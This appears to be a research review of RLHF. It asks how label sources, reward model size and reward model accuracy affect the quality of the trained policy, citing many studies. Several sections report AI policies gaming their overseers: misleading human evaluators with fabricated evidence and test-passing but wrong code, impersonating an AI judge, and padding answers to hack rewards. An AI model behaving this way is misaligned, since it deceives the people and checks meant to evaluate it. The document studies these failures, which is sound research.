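### Human, AI and mixed labels compared through the policy

Comparisons that hold the training method fixed have produced conflicting results on whether human labels are better than AI labels. Lee and colleagues found in 2023 that the two performed comparably, according to *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026). In AlpacaFarm, crowdworkers' labels produced a better policy than GPT-4's, even though the crowdworkers were less consistent.

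Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, also tested a mixture, sending only the hardest pairs to people. Their method works as follows:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trains on the labels.
2. The software sorts the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's label. Strong agreement suggests an easy pair with a correct label.
3. Where the reward model strongly disagrees, the software flips the label. People label pairs from the uncertain region next to these.
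4. A new reward model trains on the human labels and the labels that look safest, and the cycle repeats.
5. The final reward model labels the whole dataset, and a policy trains on the result with DPO.

People labelled only 6–7% of the pairs. The table shows how often each policy beat the starting model on two datasets, HH-RLHF (conversations) and TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts), with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge.

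| Source of labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people relabelling 6–7% at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |

The first three rows are what one would expect if more accurate labels gave better policies, but the last row is not. The human labels are the reference for accuracy, so they score 100% by definition, while RLTHF's reward models matched them on only about 90% of test pairs.

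Xu and colleagues suggest that the human labels contain noise and bias, which RLTHF partly filters out. If so, RLTHF's labels may be closer to true quality even though they match the reference labels less often.

The result may also be partly due to chance. GPT-4o agreed with people on about 75% of HH-RLHF pairs, so relabelling a random 6% would have changed only about 1.5% of the labels. Yet win rate rose by 3.3 points, which suggests that chance can move these figures by a few points. RLTHF's lead over human labels was smaller, at 2.4 and 2.1 points, though it appeared on both datasets.

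Evidence on expert and crowd labels is thinner. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that well-structured, verified labels made under clear guidelines improved reward models on every benchmark tested, but this result concerns reward models, not the policies trained with them. A comparison of 14 preference datasets, covered in the next section, does measure policy quality, but the datasets differ in their prompts and answers as well as their labels. It is also hard to grade individual annotators by the policy they help to train because, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out, the policy's performance reflects everyone's labels together, is known only late and is noisy.

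### Why a reliable contrast can matter more than good answers

A policy can learn from pairs in which both answers are worse than its own. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) showed this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. For each prompt, they paired an answer from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, which averaged 57.5, with one from a 1.5-billion-parameter version, which averaged 45.8. They always marked the larger model's answer as preferred, without anyone reading either answer.

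DPO on these pairs raised the policy's average to 63.4. DPO on the original Tülu 3 preference data gave 63.0, even though that data was built from answers by much stronger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o ratings.

In a simpler experiment, Geng and colleagues used a small Llama model that wrote an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. When they trained it to imitate answers with three headings, the average fell to 4.4. When they used DPO to train it to prefer three headings to two, the average rose to 81.1, and the model made nearly every word a heading. Reversing the preference cut the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged. DPO had taught the model to write more headings, and it went far beyond the three in the preferred examples. Learning from the difference between two answers can therefore improve a model even when both are weaker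 than its own, but it can also make the policy overshoot.

The mathematics is clearest in a model that answers yes-or-no questions. Represent each question as a random vector $x$ and each model as a vector $\theta$, which answers "yes" when $\theta\cdot x$ is positive. A perfect model is $\theta^*$, and the cosine $\alpha$ of the angle between a model and $\theta^*$ determines the model's accuracy. Suppose a student learns to prefer the answers of one teacher, $y_c$, to those of a weaker teacher, $y_r$ (with "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0). If the student gives "yes" a probability $p$, the gradient of its log-probability for an answer $y$ is $(y-p)x$. The preference update is therefore

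$$(y_c-p)x-(y_r-p)x=(y_c-y_r)x.$$

Only questions on which the teachers differ have any effect. Averaged over normally distributed questions, the update points along $\theta_c-\theta_r$, with both teachers scaled to length 1. Splitting each teacher into a part along $\theta^*$ and an error $e$ at right angles to it gives

$$\theta_c-\theta_r=(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)\,\theta^*+(e_c-e_r).$$

The first term points towards the perfect model whenever the preferred teacher is the better one, however bad both are. The second term is harmful only if it reinforces the student's own errors. For a small update, the student improves if

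$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)>\alpha_0\,s,$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the student's cosine and $s$ is the overlap (dot product) between its errors and $e_c-e_r$.

Suppose the two teachers are right about 67% and 60% of the time, and the student about 80%. The cosines are then about 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8, and the left side is 0.072. If the three models' errors are unrelated, the right side typically has a magnitude of about 0.06 with 100 dimensions and 0.006 with 10,000. So in high dimensions, two teachers can improve a student that is more accurate than either of them. Geng and colleagues proved that this happens with high probability for most pairs of teachers if training stops before the student learns too many of their errors.

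In an experiment with real language models, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Policies improved as the average rating gap between preferred and rejected answers grew to about 0.55, and then levelled off. A larger gap also means that the bigger model's answer is more often the better one, so this result probably reflects both the size of the gap and the accuracy of the labels.

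More careful labelling didn't help when the responses in each pair already differed clearly. GPT-4o relabelled the best weak dataset and disagreed with the model-size rule on about a fifth of the pairs, but the policy trained on its labels averaged 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from the original labels. This suggests that a developer may gain more from choosing pairs with a clear difference than from paying for better judgments of existing pairs. I expect this to hold less well for matters of taste, where model size may be a poor guide to which answer people prefer.

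The quality of the answers still matters somewhat. Pairs from the 1.5-billion and 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen models raised the average only to 59.3. Training the policy to prefer a 72-billion-parameter model's answers over those of a 32-billion or 14-billion one made it worse than it was before training. In those runs DPO lowered the probability of both answers, which may have taught the policy to avoid answers better than its own.

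### How training changes an annotator's accuracy

Annotator accuracy depends on the answers as well as the annotator. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how it changed when a policy trained on a proxy for human approval. They used two tasks with known correct answers:

- **Reading comprehension.** A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. One reward model had learned from human judgments of such arguments, and another from general votes on Chatbot Arena.
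- **Programming.** A 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote Python programs. Its reward was for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because human evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

They trained the policies with PPO, then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which. Readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage, while programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

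Training barely changed how often the policies were correct, but people approved of their answers more often:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Annotator accuracy | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 57.1% → 41.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 59.2% → 51.8% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 68.7% → 54.3% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

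In the first row, people ended up less accurate than a coin flip. Carelessness alone doesn't explain the drop, because readers used the full three minutes both times and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's code. Nor do a few gullible people, because most evaluators' error rates rose.

The trained reading policy invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less when defending a wrong answer. The programming policy wrote code that people found hard to read but passed the tests they thought to run. When Wen and colleagues trained policies on true correctness instead, the policies became more accurate and misled people far less often when wrong.

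*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) reports serious problems with that paper's training setup. The reward models for the reading task were not given the passage, so they could reward persuasive arguments but could not check them. The policy was given only a short opening extract, which GPT-4o judged insufficient to answer the question in 86–88% of cases. Training therefore taught the policy to be persuasive, since it could hardly learn to answer correctly from the extract.

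Chandna and colleagues then retrained the policy with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to Llama 3.1 and asked the policy to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they made the other changes but left out the full passage, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the proxy reward rose. They didn't rerun the other two settings or the human study. They also found that, in the programming task, the software had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

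Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, since real evaluators often can't check everything. That is reasonable to simulate, but their paper had presented the setup as standard RLHF without mentioning this limit. The human evaluators did have the passage, so the measured fall in their accuracy still stands for these answers. It is unclear how often ordinary RLHF produces such answers.

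### Keeping a judge accurate during training

An AI judge's accuracy can fall in the same way. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini policy on maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model judging whether its answers were correct. They used the answer key only to measure progress. During training, the judge's verdicts became less and less accurate. The policy's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then declined. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained text impersonating the judge or a critic.

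They then also trained the policy to play a critic, rewarding it for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the policy's accuracy no longer fell after its peak. The peak was also slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without the critic. A policy trained on the answer key reached 77.3%. This is one of the few experiments to track both a judge's accuracy and the resulting policy, although the judge was a model and the task had checkable answers.

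A judge's starting accuracy may matter less than how fast that accuracy falls during training. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to 50 words, but added a round in which the policy could answer the critic. This judge started out less accurate than the standard judge with a critic, but its accuracy fell at a similar rate, and the policy did nearly as well. A developer who measures annotator accuracy only on the starting policy's answers would not see how fast it falls.

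The policy learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge saw two solutions side by side, as in preference labelling, than when the judge saw only one. In debate, the critic won almost every time by writing at great length, whether or not the solution was correct, until Kenton and colleagues limited the length of critiques.

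## Larger and higher-scoring reward models in the Tülu 2 and Nemotron experiments

In two sets of experiments, on Tülu 2 and on Nvidia's Nemotron models, larger reward models usually produced slightly better policies, mainly in maths. Reward model benchmarks poorly predicted how much the policy would improve. In one comparison, a reward model that scored 19 points higher than another produced a slightly worse policy.

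Ivison and colleagues ran the more detailed study. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, and varied the preference data, the training algorithm, the reward model and the prompts for policy training one at a time. The starting policy scored an average of 56.8 across the six categories of their 11 benchmarks.

### Fourteen preference datasets

The choice of data mattered most. Ivison and colleagues trained a policy with DPO on each of 14 datasets, and the averages ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. A selection:

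| Dataset | Source of preferences | Pairs | Policy average |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, scored by aspect | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback, one overall score | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 60.3 |
| Nectar | Models | 180,099 | 59.2 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 158,530 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 58.0 |
| StackExchange | Website votes | 500,000 | 57.8 |
| SHP-2 | Website votes | 500,000 | 56.9 |
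| Chatbot Arena 2024 | People | 34,269 | 51.5 |

Most of the improvement came in truthfulness and instruction following, where the best policies gained more than 8 points. Factual knowledge changed by at most a point. Training on the 2024 Chatbot Arena votes hurt safety even more than training on the 2023 votes. The safety score of the policy trained on the 2024 votes fell to 58.1, which accounts for the whole drop in its average.

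The number of pairs predicted the results poorly. HelpSteer did as well as HH-RLHF, which is 17 times larger. The strength of the models that wrote the answers also mattered little. Ivison and colleagues built three UltraFeedback subsets of 10,000 pairs each, using answers from strong, middling and weak models. The policies trained on them averaged 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5, respectively. This fits Geng and colleagues' finding that a clear contrast between two answers can matter more than their quality.

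UltraFeedback comes closest to testing labels alone, since GPT-4 scored the same pool of answers in two ways. Averaging separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness produced a policy 0.7 points better than the one produced by using a single overall score.

Better data still produced better policies when it was first used to train a reward model. Ivison and colleagues took five of the datasets, cut the larger ones to the same size, and trained on each with both DPO and PPO. The datasets ranked in the same order under both methods, with a gap of 6.3 points between best and worst in each case. PPO averaged 0.7 points higher than DPO.

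### Four reward models

Ivison and colleagues then tried to improve on a 13B reward model trained on UltraFeedback by using a larger 70B model and by adding data. Their mix had about 260,000 pairs from six datasets, and a little under a quarter came from UltraFeedback. They tested each reward model on RewardBench and with best-of-16, and then used it to train the 13B policy with PPO on UltraFeedback prompts.

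| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 gain | GSM8k after PPO | Policy average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +5.8 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mix | 79.8 | +7.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | +10.3 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mix | 73.9 | +9.5 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

Adding data to the 13B reward model raised its RewardBench score by 18.8 points and its best-of-16 gain by 1.5, but the average score of the policy trained with it fell by 0.6. The policy trained with the highest-scoring reward model on RewardBench was the worst of the four. Across the four policies, quality has a correlation of −0.35 with RewardBench score and 0.40 with best-of-16 gain, though four data points are too few for either correlation to be reliable.

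The best-of-16 gains differ by up to 4.5 points, while the policy averages differ by only 1.2. Part of this gap arises because the best-of-16 evaluation covered only four of the six categories, leaving out factual knowledge and truthfulness. If scores in those two hadn't changed, a spread of 4.5 points would shrink to 3.0 in the full average, still well above 1.2.

Training with the 70B UltraFeedback reward model produced the best policy, and most of its advantage came from GSM8k, a set of grade-school maths problems. GSM8k is one of two benchmarks in its category, and the overall average covers six categories, so a 5-point gain on GSM8k adds about 0.4 points to that average. The policy's average was 0.6 points higher than that of the policy trained with the 13B UltraFeedback reward model.

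The ranking also depends on the benchmark. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges the answers, the policy trained with the 70B mix reward model scored 31.6%, against 25.7–26.7% for the others. When Ivison and colleagues trained a policy for three passes over the prompts, its AlpacaEval 2 score rose throughout, but its GSM8k score peaked after one pass and its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions, peaked after about half a pass.

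### Why the extra data did not help

Much of the improvement on RewardBench was in areas where the policy had little room to improve. For the 13B reward model, the mix raised RewardBench's safety score from 52.2 to 85.9, which accounts for 7.5 points of the 18.8-point overall gain, but the starting policy already scored 91.8 on the safety benchmarks.

Ivison and colleagues suggest that reward models, especially weaker ones, generalise poorly to unfamiliar prompts. This can't explain the drop in the table, because all four reward models were trained on UltraFeedback and PPO used UltraFeedback prompts. Those prompts may instead have included too little maths and code for the mix models' training in those areas to help.

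To see what different prompts would do, Ivison and colleagues repeated PPO with a set in which roughly 40% of the prompts were additional maths and coding questions:

| Reward model | UltraFeedback prompts | With more maths and code |
|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 62.2 | 61.9 |
| 13B, mix | 61.6 | 60.9 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 62.8 | 62.4 |
| 70B, mix | 61.8 | 61.1 |

The mix models' policies lost slightly more than the others, and the coding score of the 13B mix policy fell from 46.8 to 43.8. If the mix models had lacked only suitable prompts, their policies should have improved.

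Prompts made a clear difference only when they closely matched the test. With 20,000 prompts from GSM8k's training set, both 70B reward models improved the policy's maths considerably, and the best policy rose from 46% to 62%. The 13B UltraFeedback model did worse with any prompts other than UltraFeedback's. Unfamiliar prompts therefore seem to be a problem for weaker reward models, but they don't explain why the extra data failed.

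GSM8k accuracy was also much higher when the reward model selected answers than when it was used to train a policy. When the 70B mix model picked the best of 16 answers from the starting policy, 67.5% of its picks were correct. PPO training with the same reward model produced policies that scored only 51.5% when trained on UltraFeedback prompts and 52.0% when maths and code prompts were added.

Ivison and colleagues also suspect that the StackExchange part of the mix was too noisy. This is their explanation for why the 70B mix model scored lower than the 13B one on RewardBench's reasoning questions, which are mostly about code (65.9 against 78.1). A larger model has more capacity to learn wrong labels. Yet PPO with a 13B reward model trained on StackExchange alone slightly raised the policy's coding score, from 45.1 to 46.4. They did not report results for a mix without StackExchange, which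 would test the explanation directly.

A simpler explanation is that the mix diluted UltraFeedback, the best dataset, with weaker ones. PPO policies had averaged 57.3 to 58.7 when StackExchange, HH-RLHF or Nectar was used alone, compared with 62.2 for UltraFeedback. Adding the weaker datasets' labels may have led the reward model to favor some answers that make policies worse, even as its accuracy on RewardBench improved.

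### Whether differences of one point are real

Differences of half a point in these averages could easily be due to chance. Ivison and colleagues report an average of 62.2 for PPO with the 13B UltraFeedback reward model in their main results, but 61.7 in a comparison of training speeds that used the same setup. That 0.5-point gap is nearly as large as the drop from adding data or the gain from the 70B model.

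GSM8k alone contributes a good deal of noise. All of its scores are multiples of 0.5, which suggests that the test used 200 questions. The rise from 53% to 58% would then be ten more correct answers. For a policy that gets about 55% right, the standard error on 200 questions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.55\times0.45}{200}}\approx 3.5 \text{ points}.$$

If two policies gave different results on 30% of the questions, the standard error of the difference in their scores would be about 3.9 points, so a 5-point gain is at most weak evidence of a real improvement.

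The 70B runs also used a weaker KL penalty, with $\beta$ at 0.0325 instead of 0.05. Ivison and colleagues had found that larger reward models did better with a weaker penalty, while policies trained with the 13B model got much worse under one. Using different penalties is a fair way to compare reward models at their best settings, but it means that the runs differed in more than reward model size.

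The direction of the effects is more convincing than their size. In the table of prompt experiments, the UltraFeedback reward models beat the mix reward models by 0.6 to 1.3 points in all four combinations of model size and prompts. The 70B reward models beat the 13B ones by 0.2 to 0.6 points in all four combinations of training data and prompts. These comparisons reuse the same four reward models, so a quirk in one of them would affect more than one comparison. But Ivison and colleagues also repeated the size comparison with a policy based on Llama 3 8B, and the average score rose from 64.9 with an 8B reward model to 65.8 with a 70B one.

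A larger reward model therefore probably helped a little. It is less certain that the extra data did harm, but the reward model's 18.8-point gain on RewardBench clearly did not bring a comparable improvement in the policy.

### Reward models from 7B to 72B at Nvidia

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared four reward models that differed mainly in size. They started from Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters and trained them on a combination of public preference datasets and their own. RewardBench scores rose with size, from 92.0 to 93.2, 93.6 and 95.2, so the largest model made 40% fewer errors than the smallest.

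They then used the reward models to train a 7B policy that specialised in maths and code. Their main measure was ArenaHard, a set of difficult user questions for which a language model judges the answers. They scored the policy with and without style control, a statistical correction for features such as length and formatting.

The policy trained with the 72B reward model scored highest on ArenaHard with style control. The policy trained with the 7B reward model scored substantially higher without style control than with it, because it had learned to raise its reward by writing longer answers, as the training curves showed. Answer length stayed much more stable with the 72B model. A RewardBench score of 92 did not reveal this kind of reward hacking.

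Wang and colleagues found that reward models with low RewardBench scores usually produced poor policies, but that the highest-scoring reward model didn't always produce the best one. They suspect that scores above 90 are too close to the maximum to distinguish good reward models, and that susceptibility to reward hacking matters more at that level.

The policy trained with the 72B reward model also scored about 3 points higher on AIME25, a 30-question maths competition, than the one trained with the 7B model, which is about one more problem solved. Changing the training recipe had nearly as large an effect, as three recipes with the same 7B reward model gave AIME25 scores between 51.2 and 53.2. The choice of reward model changed scores on coding benchmarks by less than 1 point.

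Training an 8B policy with the 72B reward model raised its AIME25 score from 72.8 to 75.0, even though Wang and colleagues had removed maths prompts from this stage of training. In early experiments, including those prompts had lowered the AIME25 score by 2 points. The gain therefore probably didn't come from better judgments of maths. Wang and colleagues attribute such gains to less verbose and repetitive answers, which leave more room for useful reasoning within the length limit.

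They also found that prompts unfamiliar to the reward model could make training unstable or even cause it to collapse, so they used only prompts from the reward model's own training data. This is stronger evidence that unfamiliar prompts matter than the small differences in the Tülu 2 experiments are.

### Where scale carried through

In both the Tülu 2 and Nemotron experiments, a larger reward model helped with maths but did little for code. Larger reward models also made training easier to control. In the Tülu 2 experiments, the 70B reward model allowed a weaker KL penalty. In the Nemotron experiments, training with the 7B reward model was stable for only 350 steps before it collapsed. The researchers extended this to 950 steps by changing how they averaged the loss and by squashing extreme rewards. With the 72B reward model, training was stable without these measures or any KL penalty.

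Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in *Does RLHF Scale?*, where they trained a 9B policy with 9B and 32B reward models. The larger reward model raised the average score on five benchmarks, mostly of reasoning, by 0.6 to 1.6 points, depending on the algorithm and the number of answers sampled per prompt. These gains were much smaller than the improvement in best-of-n. On AlignBench, a Chinese test of general helpfulness, the smaller reward model produced clearly better results. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one had overfitted the noise in human preferences.

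Reward model size made a larger difference in creative writing. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used reward models with 0.6B to 14B parameters as judges to train a 4B policy to write stories. At each step, the policy wrote two stories per prompt, the judge picked one, and DPO trained the policy on that choice. A separate 32B model, trained on Reddit votes, served as the ground truth and gave the policies Elo ratings.

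When judges gave a verdict directly, the policy's rating rose from 1467 with a 4B judge to 1513 with an 8B judge and 1630 with a 14B judge. Using a judge larger than the policy it trained could therefore help. The improvement was less steady when judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and the policy's rating was slightly higher with the 8B judge (1488) than with the 14B judge (1437).

Judge accuracy was again a poor predictor of policy quality. Reasoning judges agreed with the ground-truth model more often than direct judges at every size, but policies trained with them were worse in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, so reasoning itself may not explain the worse policies. Within a single judge's training run, a version of a 4B reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

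The ground-truth model also gave its verdicts directly, and may have shared preferences with the direct judges. When Raychev and colleagues had a different language model compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the story from the policy trained with a direct judge in 42 of them, close to an even split.

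## The T5 experiments in which moderately accurate reward models did best

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to answer questions and found that moderately accurate reward models produced the best policies. This often-cited experiment supports the conclusion that accuracy alone doesn't determine which reward model is best. It also suggests that a reward model can be too accurate, but it doesn't show that extra accuracy does harm, because other things changed along with accuracy, and the models that judged the policies were wrong 22–30% of the time.

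### Three rewards for one answer

The policies were T5 models, which Google released in 2019, in the sizes small, base and large. The largest has about 770 million parameters. They learned to answer ambiguous factual questions with the help of Wikipedia passages. The questions came from QA-FEEDBACK, a dataset with 3,853 training items that Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) built for *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. Their annotators marked the individual errors in an answer, and three kinds of reward model learned from the marks:

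- The relevance model looks for irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text in each part of a sentence. It gives 0.3 if it finds none and −0.3 if it finds some.
- The factuality model checks each sentence against the passages and gives 0.5 or −0.5.
- The completeness model gives the whole answer a single score. It learns from pairs of answers, with the Bradley-Terry loss.

Only the completeness model's accuracy is ranking accuracy. For the other two, accuracy is the share of text segments that the model classifies correctly.

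Chen and colleagues trained all three kinds of reward model from Longformer, a language model for long texts, and saved them at many points during training. The last column of the table below gives the accuracy of a model that has learned nothing. For relevance and factuality, this is the share of the more common label in Wu and colleagues' training data.

| Reward model | Training steps | Accuracy | Accuracy without learning |
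|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2–2,852 | 49–69% | 52% |
| Factuality | 2–1,256 | 64–77% | 68% |
| Completeness | 30–5,730 | 44–70% | 50% |

They then trained the T5 models with PPO on the rewards from these saved versions and measured the quality of their answers at regular intervals. For each task and policy size, they plotted quality as a surface over reward model accuracy and training steps. They report that quality peaked at moderate accuracy in all nine plots. The paper has no table of the policies' scores, so it is hard to tell how much better the best policies were.

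### The proposed explanation

Chen and colleagues think that the most accurate reward models led to overfitting, while moderately accurate ones gave more varied rewards and kept training steadier. More varied rewards would encourage the policy to explore a wider range of answers. To support this, they compared the reward model that produced the best policy with the most accurate one, looking at the rewards and the KL divergence during training. The table shows how the best-performing reward model differed from the most accurate one for T5-small:

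| Task | Average reward | Variability of reward | Average KL | Variability of KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Higher | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| Factuality | Higher | Lower | Higher | Lower |
| Completeness | Lower | Higher | Higher | Higher |

None of the four measures differs in the same direction on all three tasks. Rewards varied less on factuality. KL divergence was less steady on completeness, which Chen and colleagues interpret as useful flexibility. Their explanation can fit almost any result if it counts both steadiness and its absence as helpful.

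A higher average reward is also weak evidence that a reward model is better suited to its task, because a lenient reward model gives high rewards to bad answers too. On factuality, leniency might explain the result. A reward model that approves nearly every sentence gives the policy a reward of 0.5 per sentence, which encourages longer answers. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the policies that wrote longer answers copied more from the passages and scored higher on factuality. The share of sentences judged error-free rose from 76% for the policy with the shortest answers to 86% for the one with the longest. A lenient reward model would also give high rewards with little variation, as in the factuality row. This is a guess, and Chen and colleagues don't report the answer lengths needed to check it.

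### Judges no better than the reward models they tested

Chen and colleagues graded the policies with three reward models that they describe as independent and highly accurate. These models' accuracies were 69.6% for relevance, 77.8% for factuality and 70.9% for completeness, barely above those of the best reward models under test. Two of Wu and colleagues' human annotators agreed with each other more often than this, on relevance for 83% of segments and on factuality for 92% of sentences.

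Judges this inaccurate shrink the measured differences between policies, as wrong test labels do for reward models. If the relevance judge errs equally often in both directions, a true gain of 10 percentage points would be measured as only about 4. A policy could easily raise its measured score by as much by learning to write the kind of text that the judge wrongly approves.

The judges were probably not independent either. Their accuracies and the two F1 scores that Chen and colleagues list (another measure of classification quality) are identical to those of Wu and colleagues' reward models. Those were also Longformer models trained on QA-FEEDBACK, so the judges are almost certainly the same models. If so, they would share their architecture, training data and many of their mistakes with the reward models under test.

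This should have favoured the most accurate reward models. If the most accurate relevance model closely resembled the relevance judge, the policy trained on it was graded by nearly the same standard it had trained on, and should have scored well. If it still lost, PPO must have had more trouble raising that reward, and the loss would not mean that the more accurate reward model preferred worse answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows mathematically that a more accurate reward model can be harder for a policy to learn from.

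Each judge also measured only one aspect of quality, and these aspects conflict. When Wu and colleagues removed the factuality reward from training, the relevance score rose from 0.516 to 0.716 because the policy gave short answers and ignored the passages, but it also invented more facts. A policy at the peak of the relevance plot may therefore not have given the best answers overall.

### What changed along with accuracy

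The reward models differed in how long they had trained, which could affect more than their accuracy. Wu and colleagues trained theirs on 2,835 annotated answers in batches of 24, or about 118 steps per pass through the data. If Chen and colleagues used the same batch size, their last factuality model had seen every example about 11 times and their last relevance model about 24 times. Models that repeat their training data this often tend to memorise it and become overconfident, even while their test accuracy holds up, and this overconfidence may harm the policy. Separating the effect of accuracy from that of longer training would require reward models that trained for equally long but differed in accuracy for another reason, such as the amount of data.

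The size of the rewards may have changed too. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, the gaps between scores usually grow as training continues. Chen and colleagues list a single mean and a single standard deviation (8.3) for rescaling the completeness scores. If they used these values for every saved version of the reward model, the early versions would have given much smaller rewards than the late ones. Because the KL coefficient was fixed at 0.3, the KL penalty would then have been stronger relative to the rewards for policies trained on early versions. Moderately accurate reward models might have done best only because the penalty was about right for the size of their rewards.

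Chen and colleagues also stopped a run when its KL divergence exceeded 20, to prevent reward hacking. If a reward model moved the policy quickly, its run could end early, leaving fewer measurements from which to pick its best score. They don't report which runs ended this way.

### Picking the highest point of a surface

If ten reward models were equally good, chance would determine which one produced the best policy, and the most accurate would come first only one time in ten. There would be a 39% chance (0.9 to the ninth power) that it came first in none of nine independent plots. The versions saved after a few steps had learned almost nothing and were likely to do badly, which makes a peak somewhere in the middle even less surprising.

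A broad peak at the same accuracy in repeated runs would be much better evidence, but Chen and colleagues list a single random seed and did not have people check the answers. Wu and colleagues averaged three runs with the same kind of policy and had people judge the answers to 200 test questions.

### Too much accuracy, or accuracy is not enough

Chen and colleagues argue for a strong version of the paradox, that making a reward model more accurate while keeping everything else equal eventually makes the policy worse. Their data support only the weaker claim that the most accurate of several reward models may not be the best one to train with.

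The T5 experiments also couldn't show what happens when a reward model is highly accurate, since none of the reward models exceeded 77% accuracy. Even the most accurate relevance model misclassified almost a third of segments.

Ivison and colleagues' experiments with extra training data also support the weak reading. So does a result from Raychev and colleagues' experiments. Further training made their 4B judge more accurate, but the judge then produced a worse policy, though training length changed along with accuracy there too.

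### Tests on newer models

Chen and colleagues recommended repeating the work with larger models, such as Llama 2. No exact replication seems to have appeared by late 2026, but several studies have varied reward accuracy for modern policies. These studies generally find that policies tolerate a good deal of error in the rewards, with no sign that the error helps.

The closest experiment is in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025). They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 reward model on HelpSteer3, a dataset of open-ended questions, and saved it at 65%, 75% and 85% accuracy. They then used PPO to train a policy of the same size on each version, and GPT-4o compared the policies' answers to 200 questions. The policy from the 85% version beat the one from the 75% version by a net 4% of comparisons, while the 65% version produced a clearly worse policy.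 Human evaluators broadly agreed with GPT-4o.

If moderate accuracy were best, the 75% version should have done best. A 4% lead on 200 questions could be due to chance, so the two may be equally good. Three versions are also too few to rule out a peak at, say, 80% accuracy. Here too, the more accurate reward models had trained for longer.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, avoided that problem by adding errors to a reward that was otherwise correct. They trained policies to write short Python programs and rewarded them for passing tests. They reversed the test results of all the policy's answers to a random share of the problems at each step, then graded the policies with the true results. With Qwen3 8B and three to six runs per setting, reversing up to 20% of the rewards lowered the policies' scores by less than 1 percentage point on average,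 and reversing 30% lowered them by 2 points. At 40% and above, the policies did much worse.

In Plesner and colleagues' runs with another policy, GLM4 9B, whether noisy rewards appeared to help depended on which scores were compared. At the last common measurement, the policies trained with 10% of rewards reversed scored 0.895, compared with 0.884 for those trained on correct rewards. But when Plesner and colleagues compared the best score from each run, the policies trained on correct rewards did better, at 0.905 to 0.900. They warn against concluding that noise helps. However, these rewards came from program tests, and randomly reversing them doesn't reproduce the consistent mistakes of a learned reward model.

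Larger errors clearly do harm. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites the T5 experiments and then compares correct rewards with random ones, deliberately wrong ones and several other substitutes. Correct rewards did at least as well as every substitute on all 11 sets of maths and logic problems, for both a Qwen and a Llama policy. On one set of logic puzzles, correct rewards raised the Qwen policy's score from 1.5% to 42.6%, while random rewards raised it to only 10.2%.

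Smaller differences in accuracy predict policy quality less reliably. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, mostly for maths and code, and concluded that accuracy measured before training predicts the result only coarsely. In one case, judges with at most 81% accuracy made a policy worse than it was before training, while judges with at least 92% improved it. In another, replacing a maths checker with a far more accurate one improved the policy by only 0.8 points. They also describe a checklist-based judge that trained better policies than specialised reward models that scored higher on RewardBench.

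### Differences between equally good answers

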